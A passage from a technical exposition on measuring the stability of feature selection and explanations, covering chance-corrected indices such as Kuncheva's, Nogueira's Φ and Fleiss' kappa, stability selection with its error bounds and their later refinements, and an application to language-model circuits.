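A correction for chance can also assume the wrong chance level. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measures agreement between models on which features are in the top k, with k between 1 and 20 out of about 40 features. It uses Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, and takes the expected agreement from a uniform distribution. If this means that a feature is as likely to be in the top k as not, the expected agreement is one half for every k. But when k is 1, models that rank features at random agree on nearly every feature, because nearly every feature is outside each model's top k. Their kappa would average 0.90, and it would fall to zero only at k = 20, where half of the features are in the top k.

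### Do large images agree more by chance?

The number of shared features is easily confused with the shared fraction, as a remark in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in random factors, such as initial weights or the order of training data. It then took pairs of models with similar accuracy and the same prediction for an input, and computed what fraction of their top 5, 10, 20 or 25% of features they shared.

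On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally led to less overlap than changing the other random factors. The differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest this may be because chance agreement is more likely on images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so its top 10% contains about 307, while the top 10% of a tabular input may be only a handful of features.

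The expected overlap of random sets allows a check. The last column gives the standard deviation of the shared fraction for a single random pair:

| Dataset | n | Top 10% | Expected number shared | Expected fraction shared | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 307 | 30.7 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 62 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
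| Waveforms | 21 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Random sets from the images share many more components, but the study measures the fraction shared, which is about 10% for every dataset. Only rounding changes this fraction, and only slightly. If the top 10% of the waveform data's 21 features were rounded up to three instead of down to two, that dataset would have the highest chance level, at 14%.

The remark is true in one narrow sense. Two random image sets will almost certainly share at least one component, while two random waveform sets do so only 19% of the time. But waveform sets contain only two features, so a single match gives an overlap of 50%, which practically never happens by chance with images. High agreement in a single comparison is therefore much more likely to be accidental on the waveform data. Averaged over many pairs, chance overlap is about 10% in both cases. Because p is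 nearly the same for all four datasets, Kuncheva's correction would change their scores by similar amounts and could not explain the contrast between images and tables. The threshold has a much larger effect, since going from the top 5% to the top 25% raises the chance level from 0.05 to 0.25.

Image attributions could still agree more by chance if they favour certain positions, such as the middle, where photographs often have their subject. If every top-10% set fell within the central quarter of the image but was otherwise random, two sets would share 40% of their components on average. The tendency of neighbouring pixels to score alike would not by itself raise the expected overlap. If the clusters could fall anywhere with equal probability, each pixel would still have a 10% chance of selection and two sets would still share 10% of their components on average, though individual pairs would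 vary more.

Comparing attributions for unrelated images would show whether such a preference for position exists, because the maps would have little else in common. Even then, the contrast between images and tables would have several possible causes. Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for images than for tables, and they present all their explanations of the contrast as hypotheses.

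## Measuring sets of different sizes

Kuncheva's index doesn't work for methods that choose how many features to select. One example is the LASSO, a regression whose penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero. It selects the features with nonzero coefficients, and there might be 12 of these on one bootstrap sample and 19 on the next. The number also varies for methods that keep every gene with a significant test result, or every connection whose score passes a threshold.

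Somol and Novovicová (2010), in *Evaluating Stability and Comparing Output of Feature Selectors*, see this as an advantage, because users often have no good basis for choosing the size in advance. Forcing such a method to return exactly k features would make the index computable, but the index would then measure the stability of a different method.

### Two repairs of Kuncheva's index

Suppose one run selects k₁ features and another selects k₂, from a pool of d features (Kuncheva's n). Two well-known extensions of Kuncheva's index start from r − k₁k₂/d, the observed overlap r minus the overlap expected by chance, but divide it by different quantities.

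In 2009, Lustgarten and colleagues divided the overlap above expectation by the range, which is the largest possible overlap minus the smallest. This keeps the score between −1 and 1, but identical sets no longer score 1. If two runs select the same four features out of ten, the overlap is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 above expectation and the range is 4, so the score is 0.6. If they select the same seven features, it is 0.7. *A Critical Study on Stability Measures of Feature Selection* (2021) shows that identical sets of k features from a pool of d score 1 − k/d when k is at most half of d, and k/d when k is larger. The score of a perfectly repeatable method therefore depends on how many features it selects.

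Identical sets score below 1 on Lustgarten's measure, but this makes little difference for short gene lists. Two identical lists of 70 genes from Ein-Dor's pool of 5,852 would score 0.99, and Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024) still use the measure on gene data, alongside two others. But two identical sets of five tokens from a 20-token sentence would score only 0.75.

In 2013, Wald and colleagues divided the overlap's excess over chance by its largest possible value, min(k₁, k₂) − k₁k₂/d. Identical sets now score 1, but so does any pair in which one set contains the other. Suppose one run selects one feature out of ten at random and another selects nine. The single feature is among the nine 90% of the time, and the score is then 1. In the other 10% of cases, the score is (0 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −9. The average is zero, as a correction for chance requires, but neither score is a sensible measure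 of the pair's similarity. The minimum score is 1 − d, so with 100 features a single pair can score −99 and distort an average over many pairs.

### Five properties and fifteen measures

Nogueira and colleagues drew up a list of five properties that a stability measure should have:

- **Fully defined.** It works for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- **Strict monotonicity.** It falls whenever the variance in the selection of the features rises.
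- **Bounds.** Its limits are constants that do not depend on the size of the pool or of the sets.
- **Maximum.** It reaches its maximum if all the sets are identical, and only then.
- **Correction for chance.** Its average is constant when every run selects at random, meaning that all sets of that run's size are equally likely.

They checked 15 published measures, and none had all five properties. Hamming similarity, Jaccard, Dice, POG and the related Ochiai index lacked only the correction for chance. Kuncheva's index lacked only the first property, Lustgarten's lacked only the fourth, and Wald's lacked the third and fourth.

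Some of the other measures have more basic problems. One measure averages the selection frequency over all features, which gives the mean set size divided by the size of the pool, so it is highest when every run selects every feature. Another uses the entropy of whole sets, which depends only on which sets are identical. It gives the runs AB, AB, CD, CD the same score as AC, AC, CD, CD, although all four sets in the second group contain C.

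In at least one case the review is too generous, because Nogueira and colleagues count a measure by Guzmán-Martínez and Alaiz-Rodríguez as corrected for chance. By the formula they give, two runs that each select a different single feature out of ten score 1 − log 2/log 10 = 0.70. Random selection would therefore score at least 0.70 with two runs, and the score approaches zero only as the number of runs grows. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the measure also requires sets of equal size.

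Later papers do not all use the same list of properties. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), a study of microbiome data, adopts the measure proposed by Nogueira and colleagues because it is the only one with all five properties. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) attributes only four properties to them, leaving out monotonicity. Nogueira and colleagues regarded monotonicity as a definition of stability and accepted that others might define stability differently.

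### Deriving the measure from the columns

Their own measure starts with the variance of each column of the selection matrix. For a feature with selection frequency p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is zero if every run or no run selects the feature and largest if half of the runs do. Multiplying by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of runs, gives the usual unbiased estimate, s².

These variances determine the average overlap. A feature that m of the M runs select is shared by m(m − 1) of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of runs. With p = m/M, this fraction equals p − s². Adding up over all features, and writing k̄ for the mean set size, gives

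mean overlap = k̄ − sum of the column variances.

If the runs select at random, every feature has a selection probability of k̄/d, and the expected variance of each column is (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d). Nogueira and colleagues divide the observed average variance by this value and subtract the result from one:

Φ = 1 − (mean column variance) / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)].

Replacing the variances with the mean overlap turns this into

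Φ = (mean overlap − k̄²/d) / (k̄ − k̄²/d).

Φ has the same form as Kuncheva's index, with k̄ in place of k. When all sets have the same size, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It takes less computation because it needs one pass over the columns instead of a comparison of every pair of runs.

Φ is also identical to Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among raters that Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. Here each run is a rater, and the two ratings are "selected" and "not selected". The observed agreement is the average Hamming similarity, which equals 1 minus twice the mean column variance. Correcting Hamming similarity for chance therefore gives the same number as correcting the overlap for chance, even though the uncorrected scores can be far apart.

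### A calculation by hand

The invented matrix from the first section has four runs, six features and sets of three, three, four and two features:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency p | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.875 |
| s² (times 4/3) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.167 |

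The mean column variance is 1.167/6 = 0.194. Since k̄/d is 3/6, the variance expected by chance is 0.25, and Φ = 1 − 0.194/0.25 = 0.22. The overlaps add up to 11 over six pairs, so their mean is 1.83, and (1.83 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) is also 0.22. The mean Jaccard index for this matrix was 0.45, but much of that apparent agreement is what chance would produce.

The factor M/(M − 1) is easy to omit by accident in software. The Python code in *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown) sets the variance function to divide by M − 1. The function's default is to divide by M, which would give 0.42 here instead of 0.22.

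For a confidence interval, each run i gets a value φᵢ, which depends on its set size kᵢ and on how often the other runs selected the same features:

φᵢ = [Σp/d − kᵢk̄/d² + (Φ/2)(1 − kᵢ/d − k̄/d + 2kᵢk̄/d²)] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)],

where Σp adds up the selection frequencies of the features in that run. The estimated variance of Φ is 4/M² times the sum of the squared deviations of the φᵢ from their mean.

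In this example k̄/d is one half, so the term with Φ is the same for every run and drops out of the deviations. The rest is (4/6)(Σp − kᵢ/2). Run 1 selected A, B and C, so its Σp is 2.25 and its value is (4/6)(2.25 − 1.5) = 0.5. Runs 2 and 3 also get 0.5, and run 4 gets 0.17. The squared deviations add up to 0.083, three quarters of which comes from run 4. Multiplying by 4/16 gives a variance of 0.021 and a standard error of 0.14. The 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.14, or −0.06 to 0.51.

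Four runs are therefore too few to distinguish this method from random selection. The interval itself is only a rough guide, because its formula relies on a normal approximation that holds for large numbers of runs.

### How far to trust the intervals

Nogueira and colleagues tested the 95% intervals on simulated selections from 100 features, with true stabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. They generated 100 runs, computed the interval, checked whether it contained the true stability, and repeated this 10,000 times. The intervals contained it in 94.3%, 93.8% and 94.0% of the repeats, respectively.

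That is close to ideal, but the interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. If the runs come from bootstrap samples of one dataset, they are independent only conditional on that dataset. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the interval would shrink almost to zero, even if the dataset had only 96 patients. It would then be a precise estimate of how stable the method is when those 96 patients are resampled, but not of how much the method's selections would differ between two new groups of patients.

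The same variance can be used to test whether two methods differ in stability. The test statistic is the difference between their scores divided by the square root of the sum of their variances, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a simulation with true stabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, and 1,000 runs each, the median absolute value of the statistic was 3.8. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so with 100 runs each it would be about 1.2, and the test would usually miss the difference. Using the same bootstrap samples for both methods is otherwise a sensible way to compare them, but it violates the test's assumption that the two sets of runs are independent.

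### Stability as a tuning criterion

Researchers normally set the penalty strength in methods such as the LASSO to the value that predicts best. Nogueira and colleagues tested the effect of also considering stability. They generated 2,000 examples with 100 features, only 50 of which were related to the outcome, and varied the correlation among those 50. They used half of the examples to choose the penalty, with 100 bootstrap samples, and the other half to make the final selection.

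With a correlation of 0.3, raising the LASSO's penalty from 0.0051 to 0.0187 increased stability to 0.63 with hardly any loss in fit. In the final selection, irrelevant features fell from 14 to zero, while missed relevant features rose from 19 to 20. With a correlation of 0.8, the more stable setting reduced irrelevant features from 12 to zero, but the LASSO missed 39 of the 50 relevant features, up from 38.

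The elastic net did better. It adds a second penalty that gives correlated features similar coefficients, so it tends to keep or drop them together. On the data with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty that gave the best fit had a stability of 0.34 and an error rate of 14%. A stronger penalty had a stability of 0.98 and also an error rate of 14%, so the error rate alone gave no reason to prefer it. With the stronger penalty, the elastic net selected all 50 relevant features in all 100 samples and rarely selected irrelevant ones.

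These data suited the elastic net unusually well. The 50 relevant features were all equally useful and equally correlated with one another, and the other 50 were pure noise, so there was one clearly correct set. The breast cancer genes did not divide so clearly into relevant and irrelevant. The experiment shows that stability can rise without reducing accuracy, but not how often this happens with real data.

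Stability is also a poor target by itself, since a method that ignores the data can be perfectly stable. In *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, Hamer and Dupont (2021) describe their earlier work on optimizing stability and predictive performance together.

### Two objections to the measure

*A Critical Study on Stability Measures of Feature Selection* reports that "Nogueira's measure" sometimes gives nested sets the maximum score of 1. The paper examines the formula that Nogueira and Brown published in 2015, which divides r − k₁k₂/d by its largest possible absolute value. Under this formula, nested sets score 1 if both contain at most half of the pool or both contain at least half, although the paper describes the maximum scores as appearing randomly. Its criticism of the 2015 formula is correct but doesn't apply to the 2018 measure, which reaches 1 only for identical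 sets.

The same paper modifies Lustgarten's measure so that identical sets always score 1 and sets with no features in common always score −1. Fixing the lower score at −1 undoes the correction for chance. Two random sets of five features from a pool of 200 have nothing in common 88% of the time, so random selection would score about −0.86 on average. In a pool of ten, where random sets of five nearly always share at least one feature, the average would be close to zero. The modified measure therefore depends on the size of the pool, which is the problem Kuncheva set out to solve.

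The other objection is mathematical. Bulinski (2024), in *Stability properties of feature selection measures*, proves that the 2018 measure may lack the monotonicity property and has a different property instead. For example, suppose a method selects features 1 to 5 from a pool of ten in one run and features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 in another. A second method selects only feature 5 in one run and only feature 6 in another. In both cases the runs disagree only about features 5 and 6, so the column variances are the same. Yet Φ is 0.60 for the first pair and −0.11 for the second, whereas a strictly decreasing function of the variances would give both pairs the same score.

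A measure that corrects for chance can't depend only on the column variances. Selecting five of ten features at random gives column variances of about 0.25, and selecting one gives about 0.09. A score that depended only on the variances would therefore be higher on average when one feature is selected, but correcting for chance requires the same average in both cases. So the second property, monotonicity, and the fifth, correction for chance, contradict each other if taken literally. They are compatible if monotonicity applies only to matrices with the same mean set size, and Φ is monotonic in that sense. The mean Jaccard index is not, because in the earlier example it differed between the runs AB, AB, CD and the runs AB, AC, BD, although their set sizes and column variances were the same.

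### The chance level for two unequal sets

Φ subtracts k̄²/d, but two random sets of sizes k₁ and k₂ share k₁k₂/d features on average. Since k̄²/d is larger by (k₁ − k₂)²/(4d), Φ subtracts too much whenever the sizes differ.

The proof that Φ averages zero under random selection includes an example with two runs that select one and two features out of three. In six of the nine equally likely matrices, the runs share a feature and Φ is 1/3. In the other three, they share none and Φ is −1. The average is therefore −1/9, not zero. The proof pools the rows of all nine matrices, and each feature does appear in half of those rows. But pooling treats each run as if it could select either one or two features, when every matrix pairs a set of one feature with a set of two.

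For M runs, the average under random selection is −V/(Mk̄(d − k̄)), where V is the variance of the set sizes, calculated with M − 1. This error shrinks toward zero as M grows, and it is only −0.02 in the matrix calculated by hand. It is also tiny for small sets from a large pool, for example −0.005 for two circuits of 100 and 300 connections out of 10,000. The error matters when someone compares just two explanations of a short text. For example, randomly selected sets of three and twelve tokens from a 20-token sentence would score −0.22 on average.

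In such cases Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters, is a better choice. It uses each set's own size:

(r − k₁k₂/d) / (k̄ − k₁k₂/d).

It averages exactly zero for random sets of any two sizes and reaches 1 only for identical sets. *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, the 2016 forerunner of the 2018 paper, had proposed Pearson's correlation between the rows, which also averages zero for every pair of sizes. A few pairs from a pool of ten show how far the measures can disagree:

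| Pair of sets | Lustgarten | Wald | Φ (2018) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical sets of four | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set of two inside a set of six | 0.40 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| A set of one inside a set of nine | 0.10 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| A set of one and the nine other features | −0.90 | −9 | −1 | −0.22 |

In the third row, the runs' sets overlap as much as their sizes allow, but chance alone would produce this result nine times out of ten, so a score near zero seems right. Only Cohen's kappa and Lustgarten's measure come close to that.

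### Should nested sets score 1?

If a set of k₁ features lies entirely inside a larger set of k₂ features, the overlap is k₁. This is less than the mean size k̄, so Φ is below 1. In a large pool, the highest possible score is close to k₁/k̄, or 2k₁/(k₁ + k₂). A circuit of 100 connections contained in one of 300 would score about 0.5.

Somol and Novovicová's own measure provides a partial argument for being more lenient. It rescales stability between the lowest and highest values possible for a given number of runs and a given total number of selections. Suppose four runs make ten selections in total. Their sets can't all be the same size, so the best possible arrangement has two features in every run and a third in two of the runs. The measure gives this arrangement a score of 1. Nogueira and colleagues consider that a flaw, since the runs still disagree about the third feature. Their case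 is stronger here, because the total of ten resulted from the method's own selections, which varied between runs, and was not imposed on it.

Whether a difference in size should count as disagreement depends on whether the analyst or the method chose the sizes. Suppose two research groups rank connections in exactly the same order, but one keeps the top 100 and the other the top 300. Their sets differ only because the cutoffs do, so a Dice score of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the rankings disagree. The groups should use the same cutoff or compare the rankings directly. If instead the method determines how many connections a task needs, and selects 100 in one run and the same 100 plus 200 more in the next, the two results disagree about whether the extra 200 are necessary. A measure that gave this pair a perfect score would hide that disagreement.

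A single score can't distinguish disagreement about size from disagreement about which features matter. Two circuits of 200 connections that share 100 would also score about 0.5, so a reader needs the set sizes as well as the score.

### "Poor", "good" and "excellent"

Since Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, Nogueira and colleagues borrowed a scale that Fleiss and two co-authors proposed for kappa. Scores below 0.40 count as poor, scores from 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good, and scores above 0.75 as excellent. The scale was meant for agreement between people who rate the same subjects, and Nogueira and colleagues give no evidence that its thresholds suit feature selection.

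Ein-Dor's gene lists get different stability ratings when only the resampling method changes. Lists from draws without replacement share 33.7 genes on average, which gives a Φ of 0.48, rated "intermediate to good". Lists from bootstrap samples share 12.2 on average, which gives a Φ of 0.16, rated "poor".

Adding useless features to the pool can also change the label. In the earlier example, adding 190 of them raised the score from 0.20 to 0.59. Nested circuits of 100 and 300 connections could never count as excellent, even if both came from the same ranking. Comparing a method with others on the same data, with the same resampling and similar set sizes, is more informative than any of the three labels.

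## Stability selection and error bounds for single features

The indices in the last two sections measure the stability of a whole procedure, so they are little help in deciding about one feature. In the invented matrix from the first section, all four runs selected feature A, but Φ was only 0.22 because the runs differed on other features. Someone who only wants to know about A can look at its selection frequency instead.

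Stability selection keeps the features with high selection frequencies, and it comes with a bound on how many it keeps by mistake.

### From half-samples to a list

Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed stability selection as a wrapper around any existing selection method, the base selector. Their main example is the LASSO. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random half-sample of the examples.
2. Run the base selector on this half and record which features it selects.
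3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Calculate each feature's selection frequency.
5. Keep every feature whose frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Most base selectors have a setting that controls how many features they select, such as the LASSO's penalty. The procedure can also run the selector at a range of settings on every half-sample and use each feature's highest selection frequency over that range.

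Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin B2 production in a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples. They left six genes related to production unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which destroyed any relation to production. The LASSO, with the penalty that predicted best, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

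### The bound and its proof

Let p be the number of features (Kuncheva's n and Nogueira's d), and let q be the average number that the base selector picks on a half-sample. If it tries several settings, q counts every feature it picks at any of them. A noise feature is one with no relation to the outcome, and a false selection is a noise feature that reaches the threshold. Under two assumptions, and for thresholds above one half, the expected number of false selections is at most

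q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With p = 1,000, q² = 800 (so q is about 28) and π = 0.9, this is 800/(0.8 × 1,000) = 1.

The proof takes five steps, shown here with the same numbers:

1. The two assumptions ensure that the base selector picks any given noise feature on a half-sample with a probability of at most q/p, or 0.028.
2. Split the examples into two halves with none in common. If the examples are independent, the selections on the two halves are too, so the probability of picking the feature on both is at most (q/p)², or 0.0008.
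3. A feature with a frequency of 0.9 is missing from 10% of the half-samples. Even if these misses always fall in different splits, the selector picks the feature on both halves in at least 80% of splits. In general, this share is at least 2π − 1.
4. For a noise feature, the share of splits with a double selection averages at most 0.0008 over all the datasets one might have collected. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.0008 can reach 0.8 with a probability of at most 0.0008/0.8, or 0.001. This is Markov's inequality.
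5. With at most 1,000 noise features, the expected number of false selections is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

As before, q²/p is the expected overlap between two random sets of q features chosen from p. It appears in the bound because a noise feature must be selected by chance on two separate halves of the data. Dividing by 2π − 1 adjusts the bound for a threshold π below 100%.

The bound applies to the whole list. One expected error matters far more in a list of three features than in a list of 30. A selection frequency of 0.9 doesn't mean a feature has a 90% probability of being relevant, because all the half-samples come from one dataset. A noise gene that happens to correlate with the outcome in that dataset will also correlate with it in most of the half-samples.

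### What the assumptions exclude

One assumption is that the base selector is no worse than random guessing, meaning that the ratio of relevant to noise features is at least as high among its selections as in the whole pool. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this assumption quite harmless.

The other assumption, exchangeability, is that swapping the labels of the noise features would change none of the selection probabilities. Suppose that none of 1,000 genes is related to the outcome, but the selector always picks the same 28, much as two of the methods in Haury and colleagues' comparison were biased towards one kind of gene. All 28 have a selection frequency of 1, so stability selection keeps them all and makes 28 false selections, although the bound at π = 0.9 would be 0.98.

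Correlation between features can also make a method consistently select an irrelevant one. In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations, only the first two of 200 features affected the outcome, but a third correlated with both of them. Once these correlations exceeded 0.5, the LASSO always selected the third feature. Taking half-samples can't correct this error because it recurs on every half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead varied the LASSO's penalty on each feature at random from run to run. The LASSO then selected the third feature much less often, but still selected the first two nearly every time.

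To test whether the bound holds under realistic correlations between features, they took the feature values from two real datasets and simulated the outcomes, so they knew which features were relevant. Over 72 settings, the number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit. They state that limit as 2.5 for π = 0.6 and q² = 0.8p, but their formula gives 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### Complementary pairs

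Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid both assumptions by making the bound count the low-probability features that are selected. They draw the half-samples in disjoint pairs, 50 pairs by default. A feature is low-probability if the base selector would pick it with probability at most θ on a fresh sample of half the size. A natural choice for θ is q/p, the average selection probability over all features.

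Under their bound, the expected number of low-probability features that stability selection keeps is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number that a single run of the base selector picks on half the data. With 1,000 features, q = 50 and π = 0.6, this factor is 0.05/0.2, or one quarter.

The result holds for any base selector and any number of pairs, even one. This includes the selector that always picks the same 28 genes, because genes with a selection probability of 1 don't count as low-probability. However, the bound now concerns the repeatability of selections, not the relevance of the selected features. Applying it to noise features requires assuming that they are low-probability. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, point out that practical uses of the method always bring back the two original assumptions.

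Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound. Markov's inequality is exact only if the share of splits with a double selection is always either zero or 2π − 1. In their simulations, this share was usually at or near zero and larger values were steadily rarer. Assuming only that its distribution has a single peak already lowers the bound considerably. For 1,000 features and 50 pairs, the table gives the largest q that keeps each bound at or below one:

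| Threshold π | Original bound | Single-peak bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 31 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 48 |

A stricter assumption about the distribution's shape, called r-concavity, lowers the bound further, but the bound then has to be computed numerically. Shah and Samworth compared this bound with the original on 62 colon tissue samples and 1,908 genes, with a limit of 0.5 expected errors and q = 8. Selection under the original bound kept 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier using them misclassified about 22% of test samples. Under the r-concave bound, it kept 5.1 genes on average, and the misclassification rate fell to about 16%.

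### How loose is the bound?

In a published comment on the journal version, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), the statistician Sylvia Richardson worked out the bound for the vitamin data as more genes entered the list. With π = 0.6, the first three genes entered while q was 3.9, which gives a bound of 0.02. A fourth entered only after the LASSO selected so many more genes that the bound rose to 3.8, almost the length of the list.

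Later simulations confirm that the bound is conservative. Melikechi and Miller generated datasets with 200 examples and 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant. Stability selection usually made no false selections, even when the target allowed several, but it found few of the relevant features. The LASSO with a cross-validated penalty found about 14 of the 20 relevant features, but also selected more than 50 irrelevant ones.

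Their alternative averages a feature's selection frequency over the range of penalties instead of taking the highest. Before averaging, it sets frequencies below one half to zero and transforms the others, for instance to (2f − 1)³ for a frequency f, which gives the most weight to frequencies near 1. On the colon data, with a limit of 0.5 expected errors, the original method selected one gene, Shah and Samworth's two versions selected two and seven, and this cubic version selected 16. A literature search linked all 16 to colon cancer, but this is weak evidence because so many genes have some published link to cancer. The simulations are more convincing because the number of false selections was nearly always closer to the target and the method found more relevant features.

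The better bound requires a stronger condition. For the cubic version, the probability that the selector picks a noise feature on both halves in three splits must be at most (q/p)⁶. But the splits reuse the same data, so a noise feature picked on both halves of one split is more likely to be picked on both halves of the next. The condition can therefore hold only if noise features have selection probabilities somewhat below the average, q/p. That is plausible when relevant features make up much of each selection, but less so when the signal is weak.

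Researchers also disagree about the threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results hardly changed for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025), in *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, give an example in which the best thresholds lie outside that range, and propose choosing the threshold from the data. They first shuffle the outcomes so that no example keeps its own, run stability selection, and take the 95th percentile of the resulting selection frequencies as a floor. They then choose the threshold that best divides the real-data frequencies above this floor into a high group and a low group.

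In their hardest simulation, with 20 examples, 1,000 features and two relevant ones, this threshold was typically around 0.2. The bound only applies to thresholds above one half, so they had to raise theirs to 0.501 to use it. Stability selection then kept between 0.01 and 0.18 features on average, so it nearly always returned an empty list. The number of false selections stayed within the limit in every simulation. Even in the easiest setting, with 500 examples and 20 relevant features out of 100, the method kept only 14 features when the limit allowed ten errors.

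A short list with almost no errors may be enough for someone choosing targets for expensive laboratory work. But the bound is a poor guide for an explanation that should cover everything important, because a feature's absence from the list is little evidence that it is unimportant.

### Vote splitting

A relevant feature can also miss the threshold because it has a near-duplicate. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. The outcome depends strongly on a hidden variable and slightly less on a feature the researcher can observe, and the researcher also has two noisy copies of the hidden variable. If the LASSO may pick two features, it tends to pick one of the two copies, with equal probability for each, and then the weaker feature, because the other copy adds almost nothing new.

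As the sample grows, the selection frequency of each copy approaches 0.5, while the weaker feature's approaches 1. With a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps only the weaker feature, even though either copy alone would predict the outcome better. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because the error bound requires a threshold above one half, and two features that are never selected together can't both have frequencies that high. More copies make the problem worse. In a simulation with ten copies, every copy had a lower frequency than many of the weaker features.

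To fix this, Faletto and Bien group similar features into clusters beforehand and count a cluster as selected whenever the base selector picks at least one member. The cluster containing the two copies then has a selection frequency close to 1. For later predictions, the researcher can replace the cluster with an average of its members, for example weighted by their individual selection frequencies. Shah and Samworth's bound also holds with clusters in place of features.

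However, large clusters are more likely to be picked. If the selector picks each noise feature on 2.8% of half-samples, roughly independently, it picks at least one member of a ten-feature noise cluster on about 25% of half-samples. Noise clusters of different sizes are therefore not exchangeable, and a large one may not count as low-probability. The researcher also has to decide which features are similar enough to share a cluster, as when using indices that give credit for similar features.

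Vote splitting depends on the base selector. The LASSO tends to select only one of a group of near-duplicates. Other methods score each feature separately, as Ein-Dor and colleagues did with genes and as circuit methods commonly do with connections. Near-duplicates then get similar scores, so these methods usually select all of them or none, unless the cutoff falls between their scores.

### Is stability selection itself stable?

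The final list can also change from one dataset to another. Measuring this means repeating the whole procedure on many resampled datasets. With 100 bootstrap samples and 100 half-samples of each, the base selector has to run 10,000 times. Nouraie and Muller (2024) report in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* that Nogueira and colleagues compared stability selection with the LASSO on four datasets and found stability selection more stable in most scenarios.

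That comparison needs a check on how many features each method selects, because a strict enough threshold always selects none. Φ is then undefined because its denominator is zero.

Nouraie and Muller instead apply Φ to the selection matrix of the half-samples, separately for each penalty, and choose the smallest penalty for which Φ reaches 0.75. Despite the title of their paper, this measures the stability of the LASSO on half-samples, not the stability of the final list. It's still useful for setting the penalty, which determines q and leaves only the threshold or the error limit to choose.

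Their simulated data had 50 examples and two relevant features out of 500. Φ was below 0.4 with the penalty that predicted best and above 0.75 with a stronger penalty. Both relevant features had selection frequencies of at least 0.994 with either penalty, so the evidence for them was very strong even when the stability of the procedure as a whole was rated "poor".

Results were weaker on real data. On a version of the vitamin data with 71 samples, Φ never reached 0.75 and was about 0.2 at the penalty Nouraie and Muller chose. The most frequently selected gene had a frequency of 0.606, and three others had frequencies between 0.53 and 0.56. With 500 half-samples, a frequency of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02, so whether the top gene passes a threshold of 0.6 depends on the random draw of half-samples. Nouraie and Muller also found that Φ stabilized after about 200 half-samples, twice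 the usual number.

### Prompts, seeds and half-samples

A circuit in a fixed language model fits this framework fairly well. The prompts are the examples, the connections are the features, and the circuit-discovery method with its cutoff is the base selector. Suppose the model has 10,000 connections and each half-sample of prompts gives a circuit of 100. At π = 0.9, the bound is 100²/(0.8 × 10,000), or 1.25 connections. For circuits of 300 connections, the bound is about 11.

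Shah and Samworth's version suits circuits better than the original because it doesn't assume exchangeability, which would fail if some connections score highly on almost any prompt, as they may. It also doesn't require a definition of a "noise connection", because it bounds the number of connections in the final circuit that the same method would rarely select on new prompts from the same source.

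The prompts have to be independent, and prompts written from templates often are not. If 1,000 sentences come from ten templates, two random halves will contain the same templates, and a quirk of one template can get a connection selected on both halves. Splitting the templates instead of the sentences avoids this, but leaves only five templates in each half. Noise is also not the only possible cause of a middling selection frequency, since a connection that matters for only one of Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates may be selected only when that group dominates the half-sample.

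An explanation of a single text has no sample of prompts to split in half. LIME's random variants of the text are independent draws, so they could be split instead, although drawing new variants is just as easy. The small number of features is a bigger problem. If a method selects five tokens out of 20, the bound is 25/20 = 1.25 false tokens even at a threshold of 100%. Tso-Jung Yen and Yu-Min Yen reported the same problem in their comment on the 2010 paper. With ten features, q = 4.57 and a limit of two errors, the formula gave a threshold of 1.022, which is above the maximum possible selection frequency of 1.

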